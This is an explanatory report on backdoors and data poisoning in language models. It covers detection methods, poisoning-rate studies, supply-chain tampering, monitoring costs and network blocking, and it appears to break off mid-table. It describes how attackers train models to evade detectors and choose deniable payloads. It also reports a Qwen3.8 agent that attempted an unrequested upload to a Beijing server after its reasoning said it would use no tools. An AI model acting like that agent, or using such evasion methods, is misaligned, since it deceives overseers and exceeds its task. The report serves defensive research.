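The new prompts formed 518 groups of ten, each on one topic. In the main example, the backdoor activated when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and the payload was a quotation from the villain Voldemort. The Harry Potter group stood out clearly, although none of its prompts expressed an obsession. So did a group about obsession with fictional series in general. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list could guess the trigger.

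Haselhorst and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made models favour redistribution of wealth when the user both claimed to work for the US government and asked for a position on policy. Banerjee and Aarne had suggested combining conditions like this to escape ordinary testing. The models' activations differed by 7.0 standard deviations more on prompts that met both conditions than on typical harmless prompts, and by 3.7 more on near misses. The method ranked topics related to this trigger far higher than chance would, though it did better on the other three backdoors the researchers had planted.

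Near misses may produce a signal because a precise backdoor has to stay inactive on prompts that resemble the trigger. To do that, the model has to distinguish those prompts from the trigger, which the clean model never learned to do.

They then imitated an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. The table shows what happened to the Harry Potter backdoor as this attacker put more weight on hiding. In these tests, the attacker trained the model to hide on both near misses and ordinary prompts.

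| Weight on hiding | Payload runs when it should | Payload runs when it should not | Rank of the Harry Potter group among 518 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attacker cannot hide the backdoor without ruining it, but this is less certain for a patient attacker. A spy service that wants to spoil only one in twenty of a bank's answers might accept a payload that runs 13% of the time, and an auditor would have to read far down the list to reach rank 86. The accidental activations would be a bigger problem for such an attacker, since even a 2% rate is far too high for a backdoor meant to stay hidden. The researchers tried this attack on only one backdoor and call their analysis preliminary.

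The method works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary topic is close to it. It also needs a clean reference model and a separate training run for each suspect model. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also wrote a few of the prompt groups to be close to the triggers, so a general collection of prompts might give weaker results.

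A difference also doesn't show whether anyone intended it. The method found a weak signal on politically sensitive topics in two Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, but Haselhorst and colleagues do not claim that anyone planted it.

### Checking one answer at a time

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method for checking whether a particular answer comes from the model's normal internal processes. The method starts with a small set of trusted examples on which the model is known to behave normally. It then makes many copies of the model with slightly altered weights and records the probability each copy assigns to the original answer and to the answers to the trusted examples.

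If two answers depend on the same parts of the model, the changes should affect them in similar ways. The score for an input x is its average correlation with the n trusted examples:

score(x) = (1/n) Σ Corr(ℓᵢ, ℓₓ)

Here ℓᵢ and ℓₓ are the lists of errors that the altered copies make on trusted example i and on x. A low score suggests that something unusual produced the answer. Keenan and colleagues argue that this should work especially well for stealthy backdoors, because a backdoor that leaves normal performance intact has to rely on weight changes that hardly affect normal answers.

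They compared their method with four detectors that look for unusual activations. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Backdoor | Four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| The DEPLOYMENT trigger | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Activates if the user's biography describes a software engineer | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Trained to hide from activation-based detectors | 0.37 to 0.91 | 1.00 |

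All three results come from a 2-billion-parameter model. The method did almost as well on the DEPLOYMENT trigger in an 8-billion-parameter model. The results include only cases in which the model behaved as its trainers intended, so they do not show how well the method handles a backdoor that works unreliably.

The method takes much more computation than checking activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs little computation, then applying theirs to the requests it flags. The choice of trusted examples also matters. Performance declined only gradually as the share containing the trigger rose to 5%. But if the bank collected trusted examples from its own work with the coding assistant, nearly all of them might contain the bank's name, and flawed answers could look normal.

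### What each method needs

All of these methods require access to the model's weights or activations. A developer can use them on its own models, and anyone can use them on an open-weight model, but a customer who can only send prompts to a company's server cannot. An executive who has planted a secret loyalty in a model may have both control over access to its weights and the most reason to refuse an audit.

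| Method | Clean reference model | Trigger | What the defender learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Not needed | Must be in the prompt | Which prompts are suspicious |
| Microsoft's scanner | Not needed | Not needed | Whether the model is suspicious, and a possible trigger |
| Lazarus detector | Not needed | Not needed | Whether the model is suspicious |
| Activation-matched finetuning | Needed | A related prompt may be enough | Which topics are suspicious |
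| Functional attribution | Not needed, but needs trusted examples | Must be in the prompt | Which answers are suspicious |
| Steering with a trigger-based direction | Not needed | Must be known | Nothing new, but it may disable the backdoor |

Probes and functional attribution are less likely to catch a backdoor if the attacker rarely uses it. If the trigger appears in twenty requests a year, these methods have only twenty chances to detect it, and only if the provider checks every request. The scanner and the Lazarus detector can find a backdoor even if nobody has ever used it.

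It is also easier to tell that a model is suspicious than to find out what its backdoor does. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) compared detection techniques on a range of backdoors, including one designed to evade them. Some techniques could identify poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. A developer could withdraw a model flagged this way, but without the trigger, the developer could not search its stored prompts to find out which customers the attacker had targeted.

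Investigators sometimes find a backdoor's payload before its trigger, for example when a bank discovers a flaw that looks deliberate. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied whether investigators can then use the model's internal activations to find the trigger. They considered only meaningful triggers, such as a particular year, not arbitrary strings. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

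### Attackers who know the detector

Attackers who know how a detector works can make it less effective by training a model against it. Malware authors similarly run a new program through antivirus products and keep changing it until none flags it. Haselhorst et al. and Keenan et al. have both published their code, so an attacker could practise against either method in private.

Defenders can make evasion harder by keeping some details secret. The attacker in the Harry Potter experiment knew the method but not which ordinary prompts the defender would use. Defenders can also combine methods that rely on different evidence. Functional attribution still detected the model trained to evade activation-based detectors, but Keenan and colleagues did not test a model trained to evade both.

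## Finding poisoned data and tampered builds

An attacker who rarely uses a backdoor leaves little evidence of using it, but still has to plant it. Poisoned documents remain in the training data, and an altered model file differs from the genuine one, even if the backdoor never activates. Defenders can therefore look for the tampering itself, though they may have to recognise a few hundred bad documents among a billion.

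### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues' *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1%. If that were true, it would protect large models, because they train on more text and an attacker would need to poison more of it.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all. The planted behaviour was harmless, since the trigger only made the model write gibberish.

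The researchers counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. Training the largest model on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest did not dilute the effect, even though the 250 documents' share of the standard amount of training text fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%.

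Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

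The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. A model may also need more examples to learn to plant a subtle flaw in one bank's code than to write gibberish, which is a much simpler behavior.

### Looking for 250 documents among a billion

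Suppose 250 of a billion training documents contain poison and a developer inspects a random million. On average, the sample will contain 0.25 poisoned documents, and the chance that it contains any is about 22%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developer has to inspect about 12 million documents and recognise the poison when reading it.

An attacker who makes the trigger rarer increases the number of random tests needed to find it without reducing the number of poisoned documents. Random testing of the bank's coding assistant took about six million requests, so inspecting 12 million documents is not obviously easier in that case. But if spies use a secret phrase once in 18 billion requests, a tester needs more than 50 billion random requests, while the inspector still needs 12 million documents. A precise trigger may even require more poisoned documents, as the loyalty experiment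 suggested.

The developer could instead have an AI model read all billion documents. If the model catches all 250 poisoned documents but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless ones, it will flag 100,000 harmless documents. A person who then read a random 1,200 of the flagged documents would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. That is a manageable amount of reading, but the method works only if the poison looks suspicious to both the model and the person.

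### Backdoors that survive later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up two of the questions that Souly and colleagues had left open. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, some of them poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

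They tried two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on Anthropic's own machines. As with the bank's name, the attacker doesn't have to plant this trigger because the victim supplies it.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the two larger models kept both backdoors after all the post-training. The table shows the share of prompts on which the agent tried to run the attacker's program at least once in 32 attempts.

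| Parameters | Folder path as trigger | Unusual characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A single attempt succeeds less often than these figures suggest. If every attempt had the same chance, a success rate of 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7%. Without the trigger, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks, so those scores would not have revealed the poisoning to a developer.

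This backdoor needed far more poison than the gibberish one. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the earlier study, the largest agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again counting 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from one training run with the unusual characters as the trigger. In a run with 20 times as much poison, the rate was 0.8%, so both results are probably noisy.

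Poisoned data is easier to find when there is more of it. If 0.1% of equal-length passages contain poison, an inspector who reads about 3,000 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned passage. An attacker might still be able to plant that much. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that developers collect, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used dataset.

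Hu and colleagues think developers cannot rely on filtering, because a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison. They prefer checking an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands. This suits the payload they tested, because downloading and running an unknown program is conspicuous. It would be less effective against the backdoor in the bank's coding assistant, which puts a subtle flaw in code the bank requested. They did not test payloads of that kind.

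Attackers can also target what developers use after pre-training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of coding agents, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on a user's machine. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training, so a company that builds on someone else's checkpoint could inherit a backdoor even if all its own data is clean.

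### Did anyone poison DeepSeek-R1?

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), the original account of the DeepSeek-R1 case, falls well short of proving that attackers already poison models outside the laboratory, although Banerjee and Aarne present the case as proof.

Pliny maintains a public repository of jailbreaks (prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules) for more than 25 models. In late January 2025, a prompt circulated that told DeepSeek-R1 to research how Pliny "liberates" models and then liberate itself. The model complied, reportedly without internet access. Figueroa concluded that DeepSeek must have trained it on Pliny's repository. The timing seemed to fit a prediction from July 2024, when a participant in an online discussion said poisoned text would take about six months to affect new models.

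The whole case depends on this one prompt. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator did not examine DeepSeek's training data, and they report no control tests. The model could have learned about Pliny from news articles or social media. The prompt also openly asks for rule-breaking, so it might have worked with any name. Someone could still check this by replacing Pliny's name with an invented one, because DeepSeek published the model's weights. DeepSeek could also search its training data for the repository.

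Even if the model did learn from the repository, it would not necessarily be backdoored. Pliny published the jailbreaks for people to use, and the account contains no example of a document that Pliny wrote to change a future model. The incident plausibly shows that public text can weaken a model's safety training, but it does not show that an outsider can plant a chosen behaviour in a commercial model.

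### What data filters miss

A developer's filters can be very accurate and still let through enough poisoned documents for an attack to work. If a filter removes 99.9% of them, an attacker who needs 250 to survive has to plant about 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this many documents would be only 0.00029% of the training data for a hypothetical model with five trillion parameters.

But a developer can discover the attack without removing all the poison. In this example, the filter would also remove 249,750 poisoned documents, and anyone who studied them might notice that they had something in common. The attacker needs more documents to get past a better filter, and each one adds to the risk of exposure. This helps the developer only if they keep what the filter removes and have someone look at a sample. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known bad documents to check that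 nobody has sabotaged the filter.

Some poisoned data does not look suspicious. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026) that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a backdoor in small models when combined with clean data. A filter that judges each document separately could easily miss such a combination.

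Banerjee and Aarne think poisoned data is easier to find once defenders know what the backdoor does. If a bank finds that its AI assistant plants flaws in password checks, the assistant's developer can look for training examples that teach this behaviour, provided it still has the data.

### Signatures and reproducible builds

Software developers can detect tampering without recognising the malicious code. With a reproducible build, anyone who starts from the same source code gets exactly the same program, so an outsider can build a copy and compare it with the official one. Such a comparison would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, which the attackers added during the build.

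Even a simple comparison of version numbers can reveal a problem. In March 2026 attackers uploaded a poisoned version of litellm, a package that programs use to communicate with language models. FutureSearch, a company whose engineer investigated the attack, notes that the upload was version 1.82.8, while the latest version marked in the public source code was 1.82.6. An automatic check could have caught the mismatch, but the engineer instead discovered the attack after a laptop froze. Stuxnet and the XZ Utils backdoor were also discovered because they slowed down or crashed computers.

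Separation of duties means that no one person can both make and release a change, so a second person has a chance to notice tampering if they look carefully. Cimpanu (2026), in *Plone CMS stops supply-chain attack*, describes an attacker who stole a developer's access token and added malicious code to five of the Plone project's repositories. The attacker put it after a long run of blank space, so the change appeared to affect only spacing. The project still noticed the code before any official release.

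A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a certain key and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. In June 2026, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages. The packages carried valid signed records of how they were built, because the attackers had used the genuine publishing system.

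A check also gives no protection if the software skips it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes this flaw in four leading coding agents. The agents let users restrict a plugin to one reviewed version, identified by its hash, but never confirmed that they had received that version.

### What these methods can do for models

A developer can sign a model as easily as any other file. Changing even one weight changes the model's hash, so a customer who has a signed hash of the genuine model can detect edits as small as those Lazarus makes without examining any neurons. But if the attacker edits or poisons the model before the developer signs it, the signature will still be valid. A malware scan would not help either because, as Microsoft explains, a poisoned model contains no malicious code.

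A tamper-evident log is a list of records in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry without changing all the later ones. If a developer published such a log of its models, customers could check that they had received the same file as everyone else. This would help against selective attacks like the one on Notepad++.

Customers cannot check the hash of a model that runs on the developer's servers. Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers regularly compare the running model with the approved one, ideally using hardware that can prove the result, and that several people approve each release. Neither measure would necessarily stop an executive who can override the rules.

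The table shows what each kind of check could detect, assuming that the people who run it are honest.

| What the attacker does | Checking the signature | Repeating the training | Searching the recorded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons data that the developer records | No | No | Possibly |
| Adds poisoned data but keeps it out of the records | No | Yes, if training is repeatable | No |
| Edits the weights before signing | No | Yes, if training is repeatable | No |
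| Edits or swaps the file after signing | Yes | Yes, if training is repeatable | No |

Repeating the training is the closest equivalent to a reproducible build. It can confirm that a model came from a particular dataset, but if that dataset is poisoned, the second model will have the same backdoor as the first.

### Why training is hard to repeat

Repeating the whole process costs about as much as training the model did. The result is also unlikely to match exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition affects the rounding. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Thousands of chips working in parallel may add their results in a different order each time, and the tiny differences affect every later step.

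The two finished models may behave almost identically and still have different hashes. An auditor would have to decide how much difference can arise without tampering, and an attacker could try to keep an edit within that margin. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who cannot reproduce a training run may struggle to rule out tampering. They call for research on training methods that give the same result every time.

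They also consider saving the model after every training step but expect this to take too much storage. At two bytes per weight, one copy of their hypothetical five-trillion-parameter model takes 10 terabytes, so saving a copy at each of 100,000 steps would take a million terabytes. Saving one every 1,000 steps would reduce this to 1,000 terabytes, and an auditor could then repeat randomly chosen stretches of training between copies. But repeating five of the 100 stretches gives only a 5% chance of including the one in which an attacker interfered.

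Keeping the training text takes much less storage. The same model would train on about 100 trillion tokens, which take up roughly 400 terabytes at four bytes each.

### Records, exercises and shared warnings

Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers record where each piece of training data came from, when they collected it and how they filtered or changed it. For text written by AI, the record should name the model that wrote it. Developers would store these records so that nobody could change them undetected. If investigators later found a poisoned document, they could look for others from the same source. The records would be less useful against an attacker who spreads the poison across many reputable sites, since a document's origin does not show whether it is safe. Banerjee and Aarne also accept that security measures like these slow researchers down, which gives companies a reason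 not to adopt them.

Their second proposal is that the US government fund red-team exercises. Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies, and specialist security firms would separately try to poison models. The firms would start with full access and full knowledge of the defences, then repeat the exercise with less of both to find out which protections are enough to stop them. One or two companies would volunteer for the first year. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

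The firms would attack copies of the training systems, because poisoning a real model could waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne admit that this is less realistic. They also do not know how to run such an exercise for pre-training, since the backdoor has to survive everything that follows pre-training. The experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests a partial solution, in which a red team would poison the data for a small model, train it through the full process and see whether the developer's staff find the poison or the backdoor. But the backdoors became stronger as models grew, so results from small models could understate the danger.

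The government would keep the detailed results secret and share only general lessons with participating companies. This would avoid giving attackers a guide, but customers and independent researchers would not learn how often defenders missed a planted backdoor.

Banerjee and Aarne's third proposal is a centre where AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies would share information about threats. The White House has proposed something similar for critical industries that use AI, but Banerjee and Aarne want to include the companies that develop the models. Such a centre would be most useful against poisoned public data. Several developers may collect the same web page, so a trigger that one discovers could help the others find the poison in their own data.

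The centre would help less with an attack an insider had tailored to one company, because no other company would have the same documents to search for. Companies may also hesitate to tell competitors about a breach. Banerjee and Aarne note that current exemptions from competition law may not cover information about data poisoning, and they ask the government to provide that protection. Even with it, a company's leaders would have no added reason to report a secret loyalty they had planted themselves.

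## The Qwen upload of October 2026: planted behaviour or rare error

Defenders who catch a model doing something suspicious still have to work out whether anyone planted the behaviour. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba had tried to upload data to a server in Beijing. Nobody has shown that the model contains a backdoor, and several outside researchers think the attempt was an accidental result of training.

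### What the model did

In *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, Constantin (2026) describes the model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as a preview of Alibaba's next generation. Cohere was testing it on a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents a security analyst's work. The task was to write a rule that detects a common attack in which someone uses the file-transfer tool curl to download a malicious script and then runs it.

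Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) reviews the published record of the run. Instead of writing the rule, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to a storage address on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, and asked for the response code to see if it had worked.

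Just before this, according to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, the model had written in its reasoning (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) that it would use no tools. A monitor that read only the reasoning would therefore have missed the upload attempt. The reasoning also referred to an earlier exchange that never took place. Cohere found such inventions in about 1% of first answers from Qwen3.8 and could not connect them to the upload.

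The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox, an isolated test environment, had no internet connection. Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the command would have sent only the test string, without the file list or network settings.

Cohere put the rate below one call in 100,000. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports the company's calculation that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 attempts. That figure could be far off if Cohere saw the behaviour only once, as the single published record suggests. For example, one attempt in 200,000 calls would fit a true rate anywhere between one in 8 million and one in 36,000, which would mean between one and about 280 attempts a week for the same service.

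### Why one clean re-run is weak evidence

When Cohere gave the model the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. If the upload happens in one run in 100,000, a re-run has a 99.999% chance of looking normal, whether the behaviour is planted or accidental. The re-run does rule out a simple kind of backdoor in which something in the prompt triggers the upload every time.

Re-running the prompt many more times could be useful, because Cohere's figure is an average over all its tests. If the model attempts uploads only in tasks about malicious downloads, and those make up one test in 1,000, the rate in such tasks could be as high as one in 100. An investigator would then have a 95% chance of seeing another attempt within 300 runs. If the upload is equally likely in every task, the same chance would require about 300,000 runs.

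Cohere released the exact tokens from the original run, and anyone can download the model's weights, so investigators could also calculate how likely the model was to choose each token. This could show whether the model rarely starts an unrequested command but usually picks this address when it does, or often starts such commands and picked this address by chance.

### What prefilling measured

To find out what set off the upload, Cohere wrote the first part of the recorded command as the start of the model's output and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. Of the hundreds of continuations it collected, between 23% and 36% tried to contact the address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to steal credentials.

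Cohere then added an option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions that included a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share that included a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. Constantin reports that the most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy.

Critics complained that prefilling had steered the model towards the behaviour. The jump to 92% supports them, because a command that saves a download needs an address to download from. Prefilling also explains most of the rise in watchlist hosts, since the model wrote addresses 23 times as often while the share of them on the watchlist only doubled, from about one in eight to one in four. These shares assume that every completion with a watchlist host also counted as containing a web address.

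Even one in four is hard to interpret without a comparison. Franzen notes that Cohere has not published equivalent results for its own models, American open-weight models or other Chinese ones. Those models might write similar addresses when given the same half-finished command.

The complaint about prefilling does not apply to the original upload, which Cohere says happened without it. Some critics suggested that the model was imitating the attack to test its rule. Franzen replied that the task involved downloading and running a script, whereas the model tried to upload something. Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher, guessed that the behaviour was left over from training. Models learn to act as agents by practising in simulated computer systems, and this one may have practised in a system where uploading test files to Alibaba's servers was routine.

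### Check Point's replays

To test whether the model had a fixed upload destination, the security company Check Point replayed the moment of the upload 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). Each replay gave the model the recorded command up to the end of the test string and let it fill in the destination (Wes, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, 2026). The model produced 52 different hosts, some of which looked like local machines or were not valid addresses.

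The 64 replays produced 52 different hosts, so no host can have appeared more than 13 times. A model trained to send data to one address would probably have named it far more consistently. An attacker might train the model to use several addresses in case defenders block one, but would have no use for invalid ones.

In a second experiment, Check Point started the replay earlier and swapped the order of two download tools in the model's check of what was installed. This changed how often the model then wrote a network command with curl. Sensitivity to such a trivial change suggests an unstable tendency more than a carefully trained trigger. This evidence is not conclusive, because some of the backdoored models that Microsoft tested also responded erratically to parts of their triggers.

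Check Point acknowledges that both experiments begin after the model has started to issue a command, so they cannot show how often it would start an unrequested upload when given a fresh task. Wes concludes that the released evidence supports the claim that the model attempted an unsafe action but does not prove that it has a backdoor.

The Beijing address may not have led anywhere either. When Franzen's publication, VentureBeat, requested it after Cohere's announcement, Alibaba Cloud replied that no such storage bucket existed, though it could have existed during the test. Le Recul points out that somebody else could now claim an unused address and might then receive whatever copies of the model send there. An attacker could therefore benefit from an accidental behaviour without having planted it.

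### Other reviews, and who stands to gain

Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch, that an initially sceptical reviewer studied the released records and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intentions. Vals AI, which tests AI models, investigated separately and found no evidence that Qwen models maliciously contact China or try to extract sensitive data.

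Alibaba did not respond to VentureBeat or The Register before they published, and Reuters could not reach it outside business hours. Cohere says it cannot tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that the company's own models also develop strange behaviours in training.

Cohere's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with its interpretation of the prefilling results. It sells its own models to businesses and governments as an alternative to models like Qwen, and its announcement asked governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models that run on government computers. However, Cohere released the record and a script, which let others check parts of its account. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that the record stops before the result of the command and that the script only has the model complete text,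 without running anything.

### Evidence that could separate malice from error

A piece of evidence helps to decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Bayes' rule expresses this as:

odds after = odds before × Pr(evidence if planted) / Pr(evidence if accidental)

The address was in Beijing. Suppose a planted upload in a Chinese model would go to a Chinese server 80% of the time, and an accidental one would do so 40% of the time because the model trained on its maker's systems. The Beijing address would then double the odds of a backdoor, for example from 1 to 100 to 2 to 100. The AI developer Eugene Cheah made a similar point by asking whether a future Cohere model that wrote addresses from Cohere's own training systems would deserve the same suspicion.

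A stronger test is whether the behaviour depends on the value of the target. An attacker wants data from particular organisations, while a training accident should not depend on whose machine the model is using. Investigators could run the same task on two invented machines, one apparently belonging to a hobbyist and the other to a defence ministry. If the upload rate were one in 100,000 on the hobbyist's machine and one in 10,000 on the ministry's, 100,000 runs on each would produce about one attempt on the first and ten on the second. In Cohere's test, the model tried to upload from an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing, whereas the SolarWinds backdoor checked its surroundings and stopped if it found signs of a laboratory.

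Comparing copies of a model can show where a behaviour came from. If only the copy that Cohere downloaded attempted uploads, someone probably altered that file. If Alibaba's original release also attempts them, the cause is in how Alibaba made the model. Vals AI found related behaviour in Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, which suggests the cause is something in the training that the two models share. That could be poisoned data or a harmless leftover, so the comparison can narrow down the source but can't show whether anyone intended the behaviour.

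Alibaba could settle the question more directly by searching the training data for the Beijing address. If the address occurs in ordinary exercises where an agent practises uploading files, the upload was very likely an accident. Examples that teach the model to upload files during unrelated work, while writing that it will use no tools, would be strong evidence of a backdoor. But only Alibaba has the data, and outsiders might not trust the company if it reported finding nothing.

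### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

CrowdStrike's November 2025 finding about DeepSeek-R1 shows that even a behaviour that depends on the target can have an innocent cause. Mentioning an industrial control system in Tibet raised the share of vulnerable code from 19% to 27%. That difference is easy to detect, because about 430 answers with the mention and 430 without give an 80% chance of finding it. The Qwen upload is too rare for any test of that size to detect.

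CrowdStrike suggested that the cause could be political training. Chinese developers have to make their models follow the government's line on subjects such as Tibet. A model that learns to treat these subjects as undesirable may also learn to do worse work whenever they come up, even though nobody taught it to write bad code. Researchers call such a side effect emergent misalignment.

The choice of target also fits poorly with espionage. China already governs Tibet, so its intelligence services would hardly need flawed code to get into an industrial plant there. Flaws that appeared mainly in code for foreign banks or armed forces would be more suspicious. An investigator therefore has to check both whether the model treats targets differently and whether an attacker would want to compromise the affected targets.

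### Deniability

An attacker can exploit this uncertainty by choosing a payload that looks like a mistake clean models make. The mistake is then about as likely to come from a clean model as from a backdoored one, so by Bayes' rule, observing it barely changes the odds that the model is backdoored.

Uploading stolen data is a poor choice for a backdoor that needs to stay hidden. The data has to reach an address that the attacker controls, and a working address that keeps recurring is evidence of a plan. Uploads are also easy to notice. If a service saw 100 attempts a week and each had a 1% chance of making someone suspicious, there would be a 63% chance of someone becoming suspicious within the first week. A careful attacker would also have little reason to use the model developer's own cloud service. These considerations count somewhat against a backdoor in Qwen, but attackers do make mistakes.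 Stuxnet was discovered because it caused crashes, and the XZ Utils backdoor because it slowed logins.

A flaw in a bank's code is easier to deny, because the attacker can exploit it later without the model contacting anyone. Investigators may still find a pattern if there are enough incidents. Suppose banks account for 1% of a coding assistant's use but for five of the 20 serious flaws traced to it. If flaws were spread in proportion to use, the chance of at least five affecting banks would be less than one in 700,000. Investigators would need to have chosen to check banks before looking at the data, since some group will usually stand out by chance. They would also have to rule out innocent causes, such as banks asking for more difficult code.

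An attacker who acts rarely avoids creating such a pattern. With two known flaws, one of them at a bank, the chance of at least that many by accident is about 2%, which would not convince many people that the flaws were planted. Acting rarely therefore makes each incident harder to find and easier to dismiss as an error.

However, customers and governments can act without proof of intent, so a developer can lose customers over a deniable backdoor or an accident that looks like one. The week before Cohere's announcement, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, as Bot Mutiny reports.

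### Ten thousand false alarms a day

A company could use another AI model to monitor an agent's actions and flag suspicious ones. Suppose the agent makes ten million calls a day, one of them hostile, and the monitor catches 90% of hostile calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The monitor will catch the hostile call on nine days out of ten, but it will also raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in 11,000 will be real.

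If a person takes five minutes to check each alarm, the company needs more than 100 full-time reviewers to find less than one hostile call a day. The reviewers would also have to stay alert after thousands of harmless alarms.

The behaviour is so hard to detect because it is rare. At the highest rate compatible with Cohere's figure, the agent would attempt 100 uploads a day. The same monitor would catch 90 of them, and about one alarm in 112 would be real. With one hostile call a day, half the alarms would be real only if the monitor wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless call in 11 million.

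A second check can reduce the workload. If it also recognises 90% of hostile calls and dismisses 99% of the false alarms, about 100 false alarms remain each day, and the two checks together catch 81% of hostile calls. This assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, but two monitors built from the same model may well misjudge the same calls.

The company can also group alarms instead of judging each one separately. In a month, the monitor would flag about 27 hostile calls and 300,000 harmless ones. If all 27 tried to reach the same unfamiliar address from the machines of unrelated customers, sorting the alarms by destination would reveal the connection. Sorting would not reveal such a group if the destinations were as varied as those in Check Point's replays.

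### Blocking outbound connections

A company can also prevent uploads without deciding which ones are hostile, by letting the agent connect only to the destinations it needs for its work, such as the site from which it downloads software packages. This blocks uploads to any other address, no matter how rare they are or whether a backdoor or an error causes them. An agent that writes detection rules does not need to upload files, so Wes recommends removing its ability to do so and confirming that it can still do its job.

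This rule also blocks harmless connections that nobody thought to approve. But the company can usually prevent a repeat by adding the destination to its list, whereas a monitor may raise a similar false alarm every day. Cornelißen advises companies to log blocked connections too, because Cohere noticed the upload only by looking at calls its sandbox had blocked. Once the list is nearly complete, a blocked connection should be unusual enough for someone to investigate.

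A company can test whether the block works by having the agent's machine attempt a forbidden connection. Bartlett (2026), in *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*, writes that two of the fixes he tried looked fine but did nothing.

Some payloads get past even a working block:

| Payload | Does the rule stop it? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
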